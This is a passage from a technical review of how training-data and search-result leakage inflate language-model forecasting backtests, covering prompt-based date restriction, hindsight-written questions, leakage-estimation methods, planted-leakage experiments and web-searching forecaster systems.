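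Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that neither result could show that the model had forgotten anything, even though the second looks like a success. The later figures are still in the model, whatever the prompt. A correct answer could come from skill or memory, and a wrong answer or refusal could come from a real lack of knowledge or from the model imitating one. They prove that, without further assumptions, such answers can't show what a model trained only on data up to 2010 would have said. Attempts to make a model forget through further training have the same problem, unless researchers can look inside the model and confirm what was removed.

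An instruction could still work well enough to be useful, even if nobody can prove it. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such instructions on three models and counted a success when the instruction moved the model's answer towards the one that fitted the earlier date. The success rate was 82.5% for direct facts, such as who was president, 70.0% for words whose meaning had changed, and only 19.2% for the consequences of later events.

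One question in that last group asked for the year of the Tokyo Olympics as if it were 2018. The right answer was 2020, the year then planned for the games, but a model trained on text about the pandemic may answer 2021. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so a model that sets aside the later events it recognizes as relevant can still miss this one and answer incorrectly. Structural breaks produce many questions like this, because one event changes travel, prices, employment and much else.

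Models that reason at length before answering did better. On the same group of questions, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which don't reason in this way, stayed at or below about 20%. However, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut its share of correct answers on these questions from 51% to 25%. They suspect that the reasoning brings up the events the model should ignore.

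When GPT-4o first restated its cutoff in a sentence, the share rose to 65%. The best result for any model and prompt was 71%. These rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model could answer normally, and got 57% where the earlier study got 14% with the same model, instruction and definition of success.

Results from forecasting tests, including the one by Li and colleagues, are no more reassuring. Eliseev and Seleznev gave models a strict instruction to ignore information from after the forecast date when forecasting economic statistics, but none of the models followed it reliably.

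Researchers can also try to hide what a text is about. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of company earnings calls, then asked GPT-4o to identify the company. It recognized every statement from Apple, Microsoft and Meta, 66% of those from large companies, and 31% of those from small ones. It also identified a call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen, including the quarter and year, from remarks about shipping delays and a large order.

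Single headlines were much safer. GPT-4o identified only about 8% of them, even for the largest companies, but a short anonymous headline also gives a forecaster little information. A crisis is probably the hardest to disguise, because a statement about closing every store at once makes the date easy to guess.

### Search results from the future

A retrieval-augmented forecaster reads search results or other documents before it answers, so a backtest must give it only what was available on the as-of date. Search engines such as Google offer date filters, but Paleka and colleagues found them unreliable. Site owners update old pages without changing the publication date, and an old article may appear beside new comments or headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organization of atomic-bomb survivors, and allowed only pages from January to September 2024. They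 got a page dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

Even an unchanged page can leak information through its search ranking, because search engines rank old pages with current software, which reflects what has become important since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the second result explained the Electoral College, which formally elects the American president. Few people connected the date with the subject until January 2021, when rioters stormed the Capitol as Congress was counting the electoral votes.

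A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology. Wuhan is a very large city, and the institute became world-famous only through arguments about the origin of COVID-19. Those results give a hint to a forecaster estimating the risk of a pandemic, even if every word on the pages dates from 2018 or earlier.

Nobody can rerun Google's 2018 software to check what it would have returned, so Paleka and colleagues present these cases as strong suspicions. They also compared two searches limited to pages from before 2022. A search for "October 7" returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, where Hamas attacked Israel on that date in 2023. A search for "June 18" returned nothing about the Battle of Waterloo, which took place on that date in 1815. A long-standing link between a date and a famous event therefore doesn't seem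 to explain the October 7 results, though one comparison is weak evidence.

Structural breaks make this leak worse because they create the new associations. A pandemic, unlike a routine rise in unemployment, changes which pages about a city seem relevant.

Some developers add a second filter that discards articles containing obviously later information. The filter misses some of these articles, and discarding the rest can make the tested system look better than it is. An article may have pointed to the wrong outcome before its author updated it. A real forecaster would have read that earlier version and might have been misled, but the tested system never sees the article.

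Limiting searches to Wikipedia and to news sites with reliable dates removes many wrongly dated pages, but doesn't stop later knowledge from affecting how the results are ranked. To prevent that, researchers can use a search method that only counts matching words, or a ranking model from before the as-of date, though both may find much worse material than a modern search engine. Researchers can also search a frozen web corpus, which contains pages captured before the as-of date, but they still need a ranking method without later knowledge.

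### Questions written with hindsight

Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a backtest in 2025 could include the question. But a forecaster that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can rule out "yes", because nobody could have confirmed that answer before 2026, when she would have turned 100.

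Answers leak when researchers collect old questions and keep only those with a known answer. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a widely used set by Danny Halawi and colleagues had resolved early, so their answers could be deduced without forecasting. In another set, the figure was at least 10%. Researchers can prevent this by keeping only questions whose answers would be known by the time of the test whatever happened. This rule removes many questions with distant deadlines, including one in Halawi and colleagues' set, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?"

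The leak is larger when researchers use a language model to write questions from later news. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask that unless it had happened. To measure how much such clues reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on some of these questions and tested it on later ones. The model predated the events, but it reached about 80% accuracy on questions with four possible answers, where guessing gives 25%.

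Writing the questions with newer models and better instructions reduced that to 55%, still more than twice the rate expected from guessing. Some researchers also balance the yes and no answers by adding slightly altered copies of each question with the opposite outcome. But Paleka and colleagues found that the questions remained far too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand.

Writing questions in hindsight can also remove breaks from a test. Paleka and colleagues imagine a company that shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. But journalists stop writing about a company that no longer exists, so a researcher who writes questions from late-2025 news will probably never ask about it. The test then covers mostly companies that survived, which makes a forecaster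 that assumes business as usual look better than it should.

A researcher studying crises can create the opposite problem by including too many of them. Suppose recessions begin in 10% of years, and a test uses ten years in which one began and ten in which none did. A forecaster that always says 10% gets an average Brier score of 0.41, while one that always says 50% gets 0.25, which is better because lower scores are better. If recessions appeared at their usual rate, the scores would be 0.09 and 0.25, so the test ranks the two forecasters in the wrong order. A model can also score better on such a test by raising its probabilities if it has learned that people ask about 2008 because something happened then.

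Asking the same question for every period, as the Philadelphia Fed does in its quarterly survey, prevents the choice of date from revealing anything about the answer. However, most of the questions will then concern periods without a break.

### Smaller leaks

Published training cutoffs are not always accurate. GPT-4o normally denied knowing about events after October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on 15 November. This may have been a lucky guess, because newspapers had reported in October that a meeting was planned.

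Leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff reduces the risk of leakage. Starting the test at the model's release date is safer but leaves fewer events to test on. Knowledge of the last months before a cutoff is usually thin. Crane and colleagues found that Claude's errors for most statistics roughly doubled over the final year. A structural break may be an exception, because a lot of text about it appears at once.

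Developers also keep training a model after its main training data ends, using ratings of its answers from people who know about later events. Paleka and colleagues think this leaks a small amount of information, and Crane and colleagues mention the same possibility, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues see no evidence that it extends what a model knows. If raters pass anything on, it is more likely to be news of a war or a pandemic than last month's housing figures.

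A chatbot's hidden system prompt can leak answers more directly. The prompt for Anthropic's Claude reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had become president in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Developers have the most reason to add facts about big changes, and a test around a structural break needs to exclude those facts. Researchers can avoid this leak by using the model without the chatbot's system prompt.

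Statistics leak later information when agencies or companies revise them. In 2002, Enron, the American energy company that had collapsed the year before, drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. A backtest that uses the corrected earnings gives the forecaster evidence that investors didn't have at the time. Revisions can also be large around recessions. The first official estimate for the last quarter of 2008 showed American output falling at an annual rate of 3.8%, and later estimates put the fall at more than twice that rate.

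Researchers can supply the original figures from archives such as the Philadelphia Fed's, but the model may still have memorized the revised ones. When Crane and colleagues asked Claude for first estimates of GDP growth, its answers resembled a blend of about two-thirds first estimate and one-third revised figure.

The model may also be wrong about which figures had been released by a given date. Crane and colleagues asked it, for each day over 60 weeks from January 2014, which month's data was the latest available for each of 13 economic series. On 20.2% of days, there was at least one series for which it usually named data that had not yet been released. Telling it to give its best guess rather than a cautious answer made it less likely to name outdated figures, but more likely to name unreleased ones.

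Market prices are the last of these leaks. A prediction market on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad opened in 2023, and users explained their reasoning on the page. A model that finds such a page can copy the price. If the price dates from before the as-of date, copying it breaks no rule, but comparing the model's forecast with the crowd's then means little. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the past market price and measuring how much the model's forecast improves on it.

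A model that copied an earlier price would do badly on a surprise outcome, because the crowd was wrong too. But if the page shows a price from after the as-of date, the leak helps the model much more when the outcome is a surprise, since the price may already have jumped towards the answer.

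## Can leakage be measured, and why does it matter most for surprising events?

Researchers often check a backtest for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, they suspect that it memorized some of the answers. Zhang and Stadie found that this check also flags models that were not trained on the answers.

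They tested five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that draws on prediction markets and forecasting platforms. For each model, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its published cutoff. They scored each forecast by its improvement on the crowd forecast:

improvement = (c − y)² − (p − y)²

where c is the crowd's probability, p is the model's, and y is the outcome. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor who mistook the dividing date for the cutoff would have suspected all four of leakage.

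Zhang and Stadie attribute the pattern to recency. For example, GPT-5's published cutoff is September 2024. The model could have learned a lot about that autumn's politics from its training data, which would help with a question resolving in December 2024 but much less with one resolving in mid-2026.

To check this explanation, they compared all five models over the same months, March to July 2026. Every gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. This suggests the gaps depended mostly on how long a period the questions covered. The check doesn't rule out leakage, because the gaps would also shrink if some models' training data ran past the published cutoffs but stopped before March 2026. That would require similar errors in the published cutoffs of four models from three companies, so recency seems the simpler explanation.

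### Why scores alone can't measure leakage

A backtest score combines skill, recency and leakage. Recency and leakage are hard to separate because both depend on how close a question is to the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie write the model's average Brier score as

m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g)

where x is the difficulty of the question and g is the time from the cutoff to the question's resolution, which is negative for questions that resolved before the cutoff. The honest score, m₀, is what the model would get from legitimate information alone, so it includes both skill and recency. L is the improvement from leakage, which is zero after the cutoff.

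A researcher can observe m but not m₀ or L. Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further assumptions, the average leakage before the cutoff could be anything from 0 to 1 − m. For the proof, suppose the honest score before the cutoff was m + t(1 − m), where t is any number between 0 and 1. This score lies between m and 1, so it is a possible Brier score, and leakage of t(1 − m) would lower it to the observed score, m. More questions give a better estimate of m but don't narrow the range.

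Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leakage. A model that scores 0.10 on both sides may have had no leaked information, or the earlier questions may have been harder for it and leakage may have improved its score on them from 0.20 to 0.10.

An honest score of 1, the top of the range, is unrealistic for ordinary questions because the model would have to be certain and wrong every time. But very bad honest scores are quite possible at a structural break. The professional panel's forecast for the second quarter of 2020 scored 0.63. If a model scores 0.05 on questions like that one, leakage could plausibly explain anywhere from almost none to nearly all of its success.

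### Why surprises gain the most

Zhang and Stadie also derive a formula for how much leakage improves the score on a single question. They assume that memory moves the forecast part of the way from the honest forecast h to the outcome y:

p = (1 − w)h + wy

The extraction weight w is 0 if the model uses no leaked information and 1 if it simply repeats the outcome. Subtracting y from both sides gives

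p − y = (1 − w)(h − y)

so the Brier score is (1 − w)²b₀, where b₀ = (h − y)² is the honest Brier score. The improvement from leakage is therefore

b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ · w(2 − w).

Even partial recall of the outcome can remove most of a forecast's squared error. With w = 0.5, the forecast moves halfway to the outcome, which halves the error and cuts the squared error by 75%. With w = 0.3, the squared error still falls by 51%.

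The other factor, b₀, makes surprises so sensitive to leakage. Here are two events that both happened, with w = 0.5:

| | Honest forecast of 5% | Honest forecast of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Honest Brier score | 0.9025 | 0.0100 |
| Forecast with leakage | 52.5% | 95% |
| Brier score with leakage | 0.2256 | 0.0025 |
| Improvement | 0.677 | 0.0075 |

The same amount of memory improves the score about ninety times as much on the surprising event. The leak doesn't look suspicious, because 52.5% is a cautious forecast and could pass for unusually good judgment about an unlikely event.

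Leakage inflates scores much more when researchers choose questions because something surprising happened. Suppose a model without leakage would give 5% to each of 100 events, and five of them happen. With w = 0.5 for every question, leakage improves the average score over all 100 by about 0.036, and 95% of that improvement comes from the five surprises. If a researcher tests the model only on those five, the average improvement is 0.677, nineteen times as much.

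Unexpected structural breaks combine a large b₀ with heavy news coverage, which could also raise w. The formula gives no special weight to breaks that everybody expected. Zhang and Stadie prove a related result for a forecaster that makes the best possible use of leaked text. Its average gain equals the variance of the changes that the text makes to its forecasts, so it can gain much more in volatile periods than in stable ones.

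The formula assumes that leaked information always moves the forecast towards the truth. It doesn't cover a model that misremembers an outcome, which would make w negative and the score worse.

### Two ways to estimate leakage

Measuring leakage takes information from outside the backtest. One source is the cutoff itself. A model's honest performance should change gradually from month to month, whereas its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. A sudden worsening of the Brier score at that date therefore suggests leakage:

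jump = score just after the cutoff − score just before it

If the average score rises from 0.12 to 0.16 across the cutoff, the estimated leakage is 0.04. This method, called regression discontinuity, needs few assumptions, but it measures leakage only on questions that resolved just before the cutoff.

Even there, the estimate can be too low. The training data may contain little text about the last few weeks before the cutoff. Some questions that resolve just after the cutoff, such as an election with decisive polls, may also have been nearly settled before it, so the model can do well on them without leakage.

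The other method, which economists call difference-in-differences, uses a clean control, a second model that can't have memorized the outcomes. Suppose the tested model scores 0.12 before its cutoff and 0.18 after it, while the control scores 0.16 and 0.19 on the same questions. The tested model got worse by 0.06 and the control by 0.03. If recency affects both models equally, the remaining 0.03 is leakage, and the tested model's corrected score before the cutoff is 0.15. Unlike the jump, this method estimates leakage over the whole period before the cutoff.

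The control's accuracy must change over time in the same way as the tested model's, though it can be less accurate overall. A weak model may gain little from recent knowledge, so using one as the control can make another model's ordinary gain look like leakage. Zhang and Stadie showed this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model. When they used it as the control instead of GPT-5, the estimated leakage in the newer Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055.

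They also tried rewording each question several times and checking whether the average forecast was correlated with its error. This method can detect leakage but not measure it, and it misses complete memorization, which leaves no error to correlate with. On real models, it also failed a stability check that they had specified in advance.

### Planting leakage in a model

Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by planting leakage. They trained two copies of an open Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text, mixed with news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents covered the same topics for both copies, so both gained recent background knowledge, but only one copy's documents included the outcomes.

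Each question was randomly assigned 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. One document improved the Brier score of the copy with leaked answers by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. On questions with no documents, that copy did no better than the other (a difference of −0.003), so the gain didn't come from the training in general.

The improvement was also larger on harder questions, with difficulty measured by the clean copy's error. At 64 documents, it rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. Zhang and Stadie estimated a single w from how far the forecasts had moved, then used it to predict the improvement in each fifth. The predictions fell within the margin of error for four of the five groups at 16 documents and three at 64.

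The formula's largest error was on the hardest questions, where it predicted too much improvement. The results imply that w was about 0.5 on the easier questions but only 0.16 on the hardest fifth. The model had received just as many documents about the hard questions, but they changed its forecasts less. A formula that uses one average w therefore gives only an upper bound on the improvement for the hardest questions.

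This reduces the concern about surprising events but doesn't remove it. If w is 0.16 for the event with an honest forecast of 5%, the improvement falls from 0.677 to about 0.27, which is still around 35 times the improvement on the 90% event with w = 0.5.

Sorting questions by the clean copy's error may also exaggerate the pattern, because the hardest group will include questions on which the clean copy was unlucky. The other copy might have done better on those anyway. Zhang and Stadie therefore also sorted the questions by how uncertain the crowd was beforehand. At 16 documents, the most uncertain third showed no improvement, although the formula predicted one of 0.125.

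But that check does not isolate surprising events, because it counts a crowd forecast of 5% as fairly certain. A shock that the crowd thought very unlikely would therefore fall among the "easy" questions. The experiment also gave hard and easy questions the same number of documents on average, whereas real training data contains far more text about a financial crisis than about an uneventful quarter.

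When leakage was planted, the jump at the cutoff overstated the average improvement per question. The copy with the answers had a jump of 0.052, compared with an insignificant 0.012 for the clean copy, but the true average improvement was only 0.024 per question. Much of the difference arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the model lean towards "no" on other questions too. This did little harm before the artificial cutoff, when most answers were "no", but it made the later scores worse by 0.028. Zhang and Stadie therefore treat a jump as the total effect of contamination on the scores, not as the improvement on each memorized question. They suspect that ordinary training data causes a smaller lean.

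### What the methods found in released models

Zhang and Stadie then used the clean-control method on five released models, with July 2025 as the dividing date and GPT-5 as the control. All five did better on the earlier questions, but none showed significant leakage after the correction.

| Model | Better score on earlier questions | Estimated leakage | Detection floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
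| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

The detection floor is the smallest true leakage that the test would have an 80% chance of finding. All five floors are high. In the planting experiment, 16 documents about every question would have improved the average score by about 0.04, which is less than any of the floors. The negative estimates for DeepSeek and GLM were statistically significant, which suggests that GPT-5 was not a perfect control. Qwen3.5 may have memorized outcomes from both before and after July 2025, because its cutoff is known only to be some time in 2026. The test would miss leakage that affected both periods equally.

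An average can also hide a large effect on surprises. In the example with 100 unlikely events, leakage improved the average score by 0.036, also below every floor, but improved the score on each surprise by 0.677. A model could therefore pass this test on a broad set of questions and still have badly inflated scores on the few that involved a break.

Testing for a jump at each model's own cutoff gave similar results. DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no significant jump compared with two other models, with detection floors from 0.053 to 0.111. The method can detect leakage if it is large enough. On dated programming problems, where earlier work had documented contamination, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed significant jumps at their own cutoffs, equal to 9.0 and 9.5 percentage points in the share of problems solved.

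A more sensitive comparison did find a jump for GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models submitted before anyone knew the outcomes, so those forecasts can't contain leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's later answers to the same questions with archived forecasts from two related models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

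The earlier comparison may have missed this jump because the other two models had cutoffs in January 2026. They could have memorized many of the same outcomes, which would hide leakage in GPT-5.5.

The evidence for GPT-5.5 is good but rests on only 60 questions before the cutoff and 339 after it. Similar comparisons at dates without a cutoff produced jumps of up to 0.048, so some of the 0.078 could be noise. When Zhang and Stadie moved the assumed cutoff back by 60 days, they expected a jump of 0.042 but got −0.017, although only 18 questions fell before the earlier date. They describe the result as a sign of contamination at the cutoff. It doesn't measure how much leakage would improve GPT-5.5's forecasts of older events such as the 2008 crisis.

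### Testing whether accuracy depends on recall

Gao and colleagues developed a test that needs neither a known cutoff nor a second model. On 28 July 2020, a headline read "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients". Llama 3.3 rated it as good news for the share price, with full confidence, and the next day the shares traded up roughly 318%. But when the researchers gave the model only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date, it still gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%, so it could have recalled the rise without using the headline.

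One example can't show whether memory generally affects the forecasts. Gao and colleagues therefore measured recall for each company and day as the total probability that the model gave to "up" and "down" rather than "unknown". They then checked whether the model's reading of headlines predicted returns better when recall was high:

next-day return = a·F + b·R + d·(F × R) + controls + error

F is 1 if the model classified the headline as good, 0 if neutral and −1 if bad, and R is the recall measure. If memory affects the forecasts, d should be positive.

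Across 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, the model's ratings were more strongly associated with next-day returns when its recall was higher. A rating of "good" rather than "neutral" went with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when recall was zero and 0.30 points higher when recall was complete. The pattern was similar but weaker when the model used earnings calls to predict companies' investment.

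Gao and colleagues write the leaked part of a forecast as γRε, where ε is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted and γ is how strongly memory affects the forecast. The squared error is then proportional to (1 − γR)², as in the formula for surprises, with γR in place of w. Their test can show that γ is above zero but doesn't estimate it, so it can't produce a corrected score.

Forecasts made without leakage could also give a positive d if prices react more strongly to news on the days that journalists cover most. Gao and colleagues checked headlines from 2024, after the model's cutoff, and found no significant effect of recall. This is weak reassurance, because recall was practically zero for every headline, so the regression had too little variation in recall to detect an effect. The 2024 data do show that the model had real skill, since its reading of headlines predicted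 returns about twice as strongly as in the earlier years, when memory could have helped.

The yearly recall figures also reveal a problem with looking for a jump at the cutoff. In their slides on the test, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, report these averages for the stock headlines:

| Year | Average recall |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.38 |
| 2020 | 0.88 |
| 2021 | 0.39 |
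| 2022 | 0.18 |
| 2023 | 0.016 |
| 2024 | 0.000 |

Llama 3.3's cutoff is December 2023, but its recall had almost disappeared by the start of that year. A search for a jump at the cutoff would probably find nothing, even though a backtest on 2020 would be badly exposed to leakage. Recall also spiked during well-known crises. For the earnings calls, where recall was much rarer, average recall rose from 0.005 in 2007 to 0.045 in 2008.

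### Giving the model a false date

Eliseev and Seleznev test for leakage by changing the date in the prompt. One version is the May 2005 prompt that asked Kimi-K2 for the interest rate a year later. The other has the same statistics and the same ban on other knowledge from after May 2002, but gives the date as February 2030. Both versions permit the same information, so the two sets of forecasts should look the same if the model follows the ban.

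They ran this test on Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, asking for forecasts of US interest rates, inflation and growth at 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025. They compared how the answers to the two versions were distributed. All three models failed the test for all three statistics, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The differences were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic in 2020.

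The models' explanations help show why. In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation was 3.7% and the interest rate was 1%. When given the true date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession. When the date was changed to 2030, their explanations put more emphasis on inflation, and all three models forecast higher growth, inflation and interest rates. DeepSeek didn't always refer directly to events from the forbidden period, and its reasoning for the true date often looked sound on its own.

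A model can fail this test without using information from the future, because the rule also forbade knowledge from the three years before the forecast date. For example, a forecaster in November 2008 would have known that the investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed two months earlier, and using that knowledge would be legitimate in an ordinary backtest.

Eliseev and Seleznev ran a second version of the test that allowed the models to use any information up to the forecast date. The models failed again, but this may only be because the true date led them to draw on real conditions at the time. Leakage was clear in at least one case. Given a forecast date of August 2008, Qwen3 referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009 when forecasting inflation for July 2009.

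A model might also respond to the date itself, for example by giving different forecasts for different seasons. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev set the permitted-knowledge date close to the models' release and compared forecasts for various future dates, about which nothing could have leaked. The forecasts varied, but usually much less than they had between the true and false dates. Date sensitivity therefore explains some of the failures, but probably not the large differences around the crises.

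### Using these tests on breaks alone

Suppose a researcher backtests GPT-5.5 only on the twelve American recessions that began between 1948 and 2020. The researcher couldn't usefully estimate a jump in performance at the model's training cutoff, because the last of those recessions began almost six years before it. For each recession, a clean control would need a model whose training data ended before the outcome was known. To separate leakage from recency, the researcher would also need comparable recessions after GPT-5.5's cutoff. Even then, twelve cases would probably be too few to detect anything but a very large leakage effect.

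The test by Gao and colleagues would have a different problem, because it compares forecasts with high and low recall, and a current model probably recalls all twelve recessions. The researcher could still ask the model about each recession using only the date. A confident answer would be a warning sign, though it wouldn't show that memory had changed the forecast. A refusal wouldn't rule out leakage, since the model might have absorbed related information without directly recalling the outcome. Adding ordinary quarters would make the comparison possible, but a positive result would then apply to the whole sample and not to the recessions in particular.

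The false-date test is the most practical of these when there are only a few breaks to study, because it works on one date at a time. But the figures from a break can be unusual enough to reveal the real date. If the prompt includes the collapse in output from the spring of 2020, a model may recognize the pandemic even when told that it is 2030. It could then use the same memory in both versions of the prompt and pass the test. Eliseev and Seleznev acknowledge this possibility in general, although they rarely found explicit references to forbidden events in the answers with false dates.

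None of these methods could give a trustworthy corrected score for the twelve recessions, but the researcher could use the formula to calculate how much memory would explain a given score. Suppose that, without leakage, a model would have given the panel's 20.8% chance of a fall in output in the second quarter of 2020. A score of 0.25 would then require a w of about 0.37, and a score of 0.05 would require about 0.72. In the planting experiment, 64 documents per question produced an average w of 0.42. The training data of a current model probably contains far more than 64 documents about the 2020 recession, so even a score of 0.05 would be weak evidence of foresight.

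## How do forecasting systems that search the web work, and how can they be tested on the past?

A language model has no information about events after its training cutoff, so without search it tends to assume that old patterns have continued. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) asked eight models, as if it were 1 July 2026, whether the Bank of Korea would keep its interest rate at 2.5% later that month. The bank had held its rate at meeting after meeting, and without search the models put the probability of another hold at 60 to 83%. When they could search for news from before 1 July, they found a split vote on the bank's committee, guidance from its governor and accelerating inflation. All eight then put the probability of a hold at 30% or less, and the bank raised the rate.

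The signs of this turning point were already public, so the models only had to find them. Testing that ability on past events is difficult because researchers have to recreate what a search would have found on the as-of date.

### One question through the pipeline

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an early retrieval-augmented forecaster that came close to the crowd forecast. One question in their data, from April 2023, was whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May. SpaceX had just called off a launch because of a frozen valve.

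The system first writes search queries, some from the question itself and others from sub-questions, which for Starship might cover the valve repair or the history of delays. It sends them to two news services and collects articles published between the question's opening and the as-of date. A cheaper model rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, discards those with low ratings and summarizes the rest.

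The forecasting model receives the 15 most relevant summaries, with instructions to restate the question, argue for and against the event, weigh the arguments and give a probability. It must then check the probability for overconfidence and compare it with historical frequencies. The system produces six forecasts, three from GPT-4 and three from a version of GPT-4 with extra training, and combines them with an average that limits the effect of extreme values.

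Even the choice of as-of dates can leak an answer. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early only if the answer is yes, as when Starship lifted off on 20 April. If researchers spaced their as-of dates between the opening and the resolution, an unusually early set of dates would hint at "yes". Halawi and colleagues instead spaced them between the opening and the published deadline, then dropped any that fell after the resolution. For a question with a deadline 70 days after opening, the dates would fall roughly 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69 days in.

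On 914 questions that opened after the models' cutoffs, the system's Brier score was 0.179 and the crowd's was 0.149. Removing the extra training worsened the system's score to 0.186, and also removing search worsened it to 0.206, so search helped about three times as much as the training. Standard recalibration methods didn't improve the forecasts, which were already well calibrated.

The extra training may make the model's forecasts worse around a structural break. Halawi and colleagues trained the model on forecasts that had beaten the crowd, but to prevent overconfidence they left out any that differed from the crowd forecast by more than 15 percentage points. They also averaged the rest with the crowd forecast. This trains the model to stay near the crowd, which would presumably reduce its accuracy most when the outcome is a surprise.

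### What the AIA Forecaster added

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents, each a copy of OpenAI's o3 model, research the question separately. Each agent reads the results of one search before choosing the next, whereas the system by Halawi and colleagues wrote its queries in advance. A supervisor agent then compares the ten forecasts, and a statistical correction adjusts the final probability.

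Alur and colleagues tested the parts on 498 questions from ForecastBench:

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Search with queries written in advance | 0.1174 |
| Search with each query based on earlier results | 0.1140 |
| The same search, with the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Full system, with the statistical correction | 0.1076 |

The search engine also mattered. With a weaker one, forecasts based on queries written in advance scored 0.1217, hardly better than forecasts made without search. This may explain why some earlier studies found that search didn't help. Averaging forecasts helped too, since a single forecast with the better search engine scored 0.1182.

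Search made a much larger difference in a live test. In August 2025 the team ran the system on open prediction-market questions. On the 64 that closed by 26 August, it scored 0.10 with search and 0.36 without. The sample is small, but 0.36 is far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The model's training data had ended more than a year earlier, so without search it was often confidently wrong about things that had changed since then.

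When Alur and colleagues asked a language model to combine the ten forecasts, it gave too much weight to outliers and scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average. To avoid this, the supervisor identifies what the agents disagree about and searches for evidence to settle it. The system uses the supervisor's forecast only if the supervisor reports high confidence, and otherwise keeps the average.

A supervisor could be valuable at a break, when one agent may have found a decisive report that the others missed. If nine agents forecast 10% and that agent forecasts 80%, the average is only 17%, but a supervisor could check the report. The published tests cover ordinary questions, however, and even there the benefit is uncertain, since Alur and colleagues report the same score of 0.1076 for the full system and for the plain average after correction.

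They also checked for leaks, because their search engines sometimes returned later information despite a date limit. They estimate that this affected about 1.65% of search results. Removing everything an automatic leak detector flagged changed the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. However, a manual check of 502 results showed that the detector had missed nine of 25 leaks.

A harsher check replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags, and the score rose only to 0.1166. Even this check could understate the problem for surprises, because it assumes that a forecast made without leaked information would have scored 0.25, and such forecasts score much worse when the outcome is a surprise.

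Leakage also depends on which model writes the queries. On a different set of questions, an open-weight OpenAI model seemed to beat every other model tested, but 17% of its searches turned out to have returned information from after the forecast date, affecting 57% of the questions.

### How recalibration could hurt at a break

Language models tend to hedge by giving probabilities too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues correct this with a form of Platt scaling, which multiplies the log odds of each forecast p by √3 to get a new forecast p′:

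log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = √3 × log(p / (1 − p))

The correction raises a forecast of 60% to 67% and lowers one of 20.8% to 9.0%. The Philadelphia Fed's panel gave a 20.8% chance that US output would fall in the second quarter of 2020. Output did fall, so if a model had made the same forecast, the correction would have worsened its Brier score from 0.63 to 0.83.

The correction still improves the expected score if the event's true frequency is below about 15%, and so closer to 9.0% than to 20.8%. In calm years, events to which a model gives a 20.8% chance may well happen only 9% of the time. If a break raises that frequency to 30%, the same correction makes the forecasts worse, because the model's original, more hedged forecast was closer to the true frequency.

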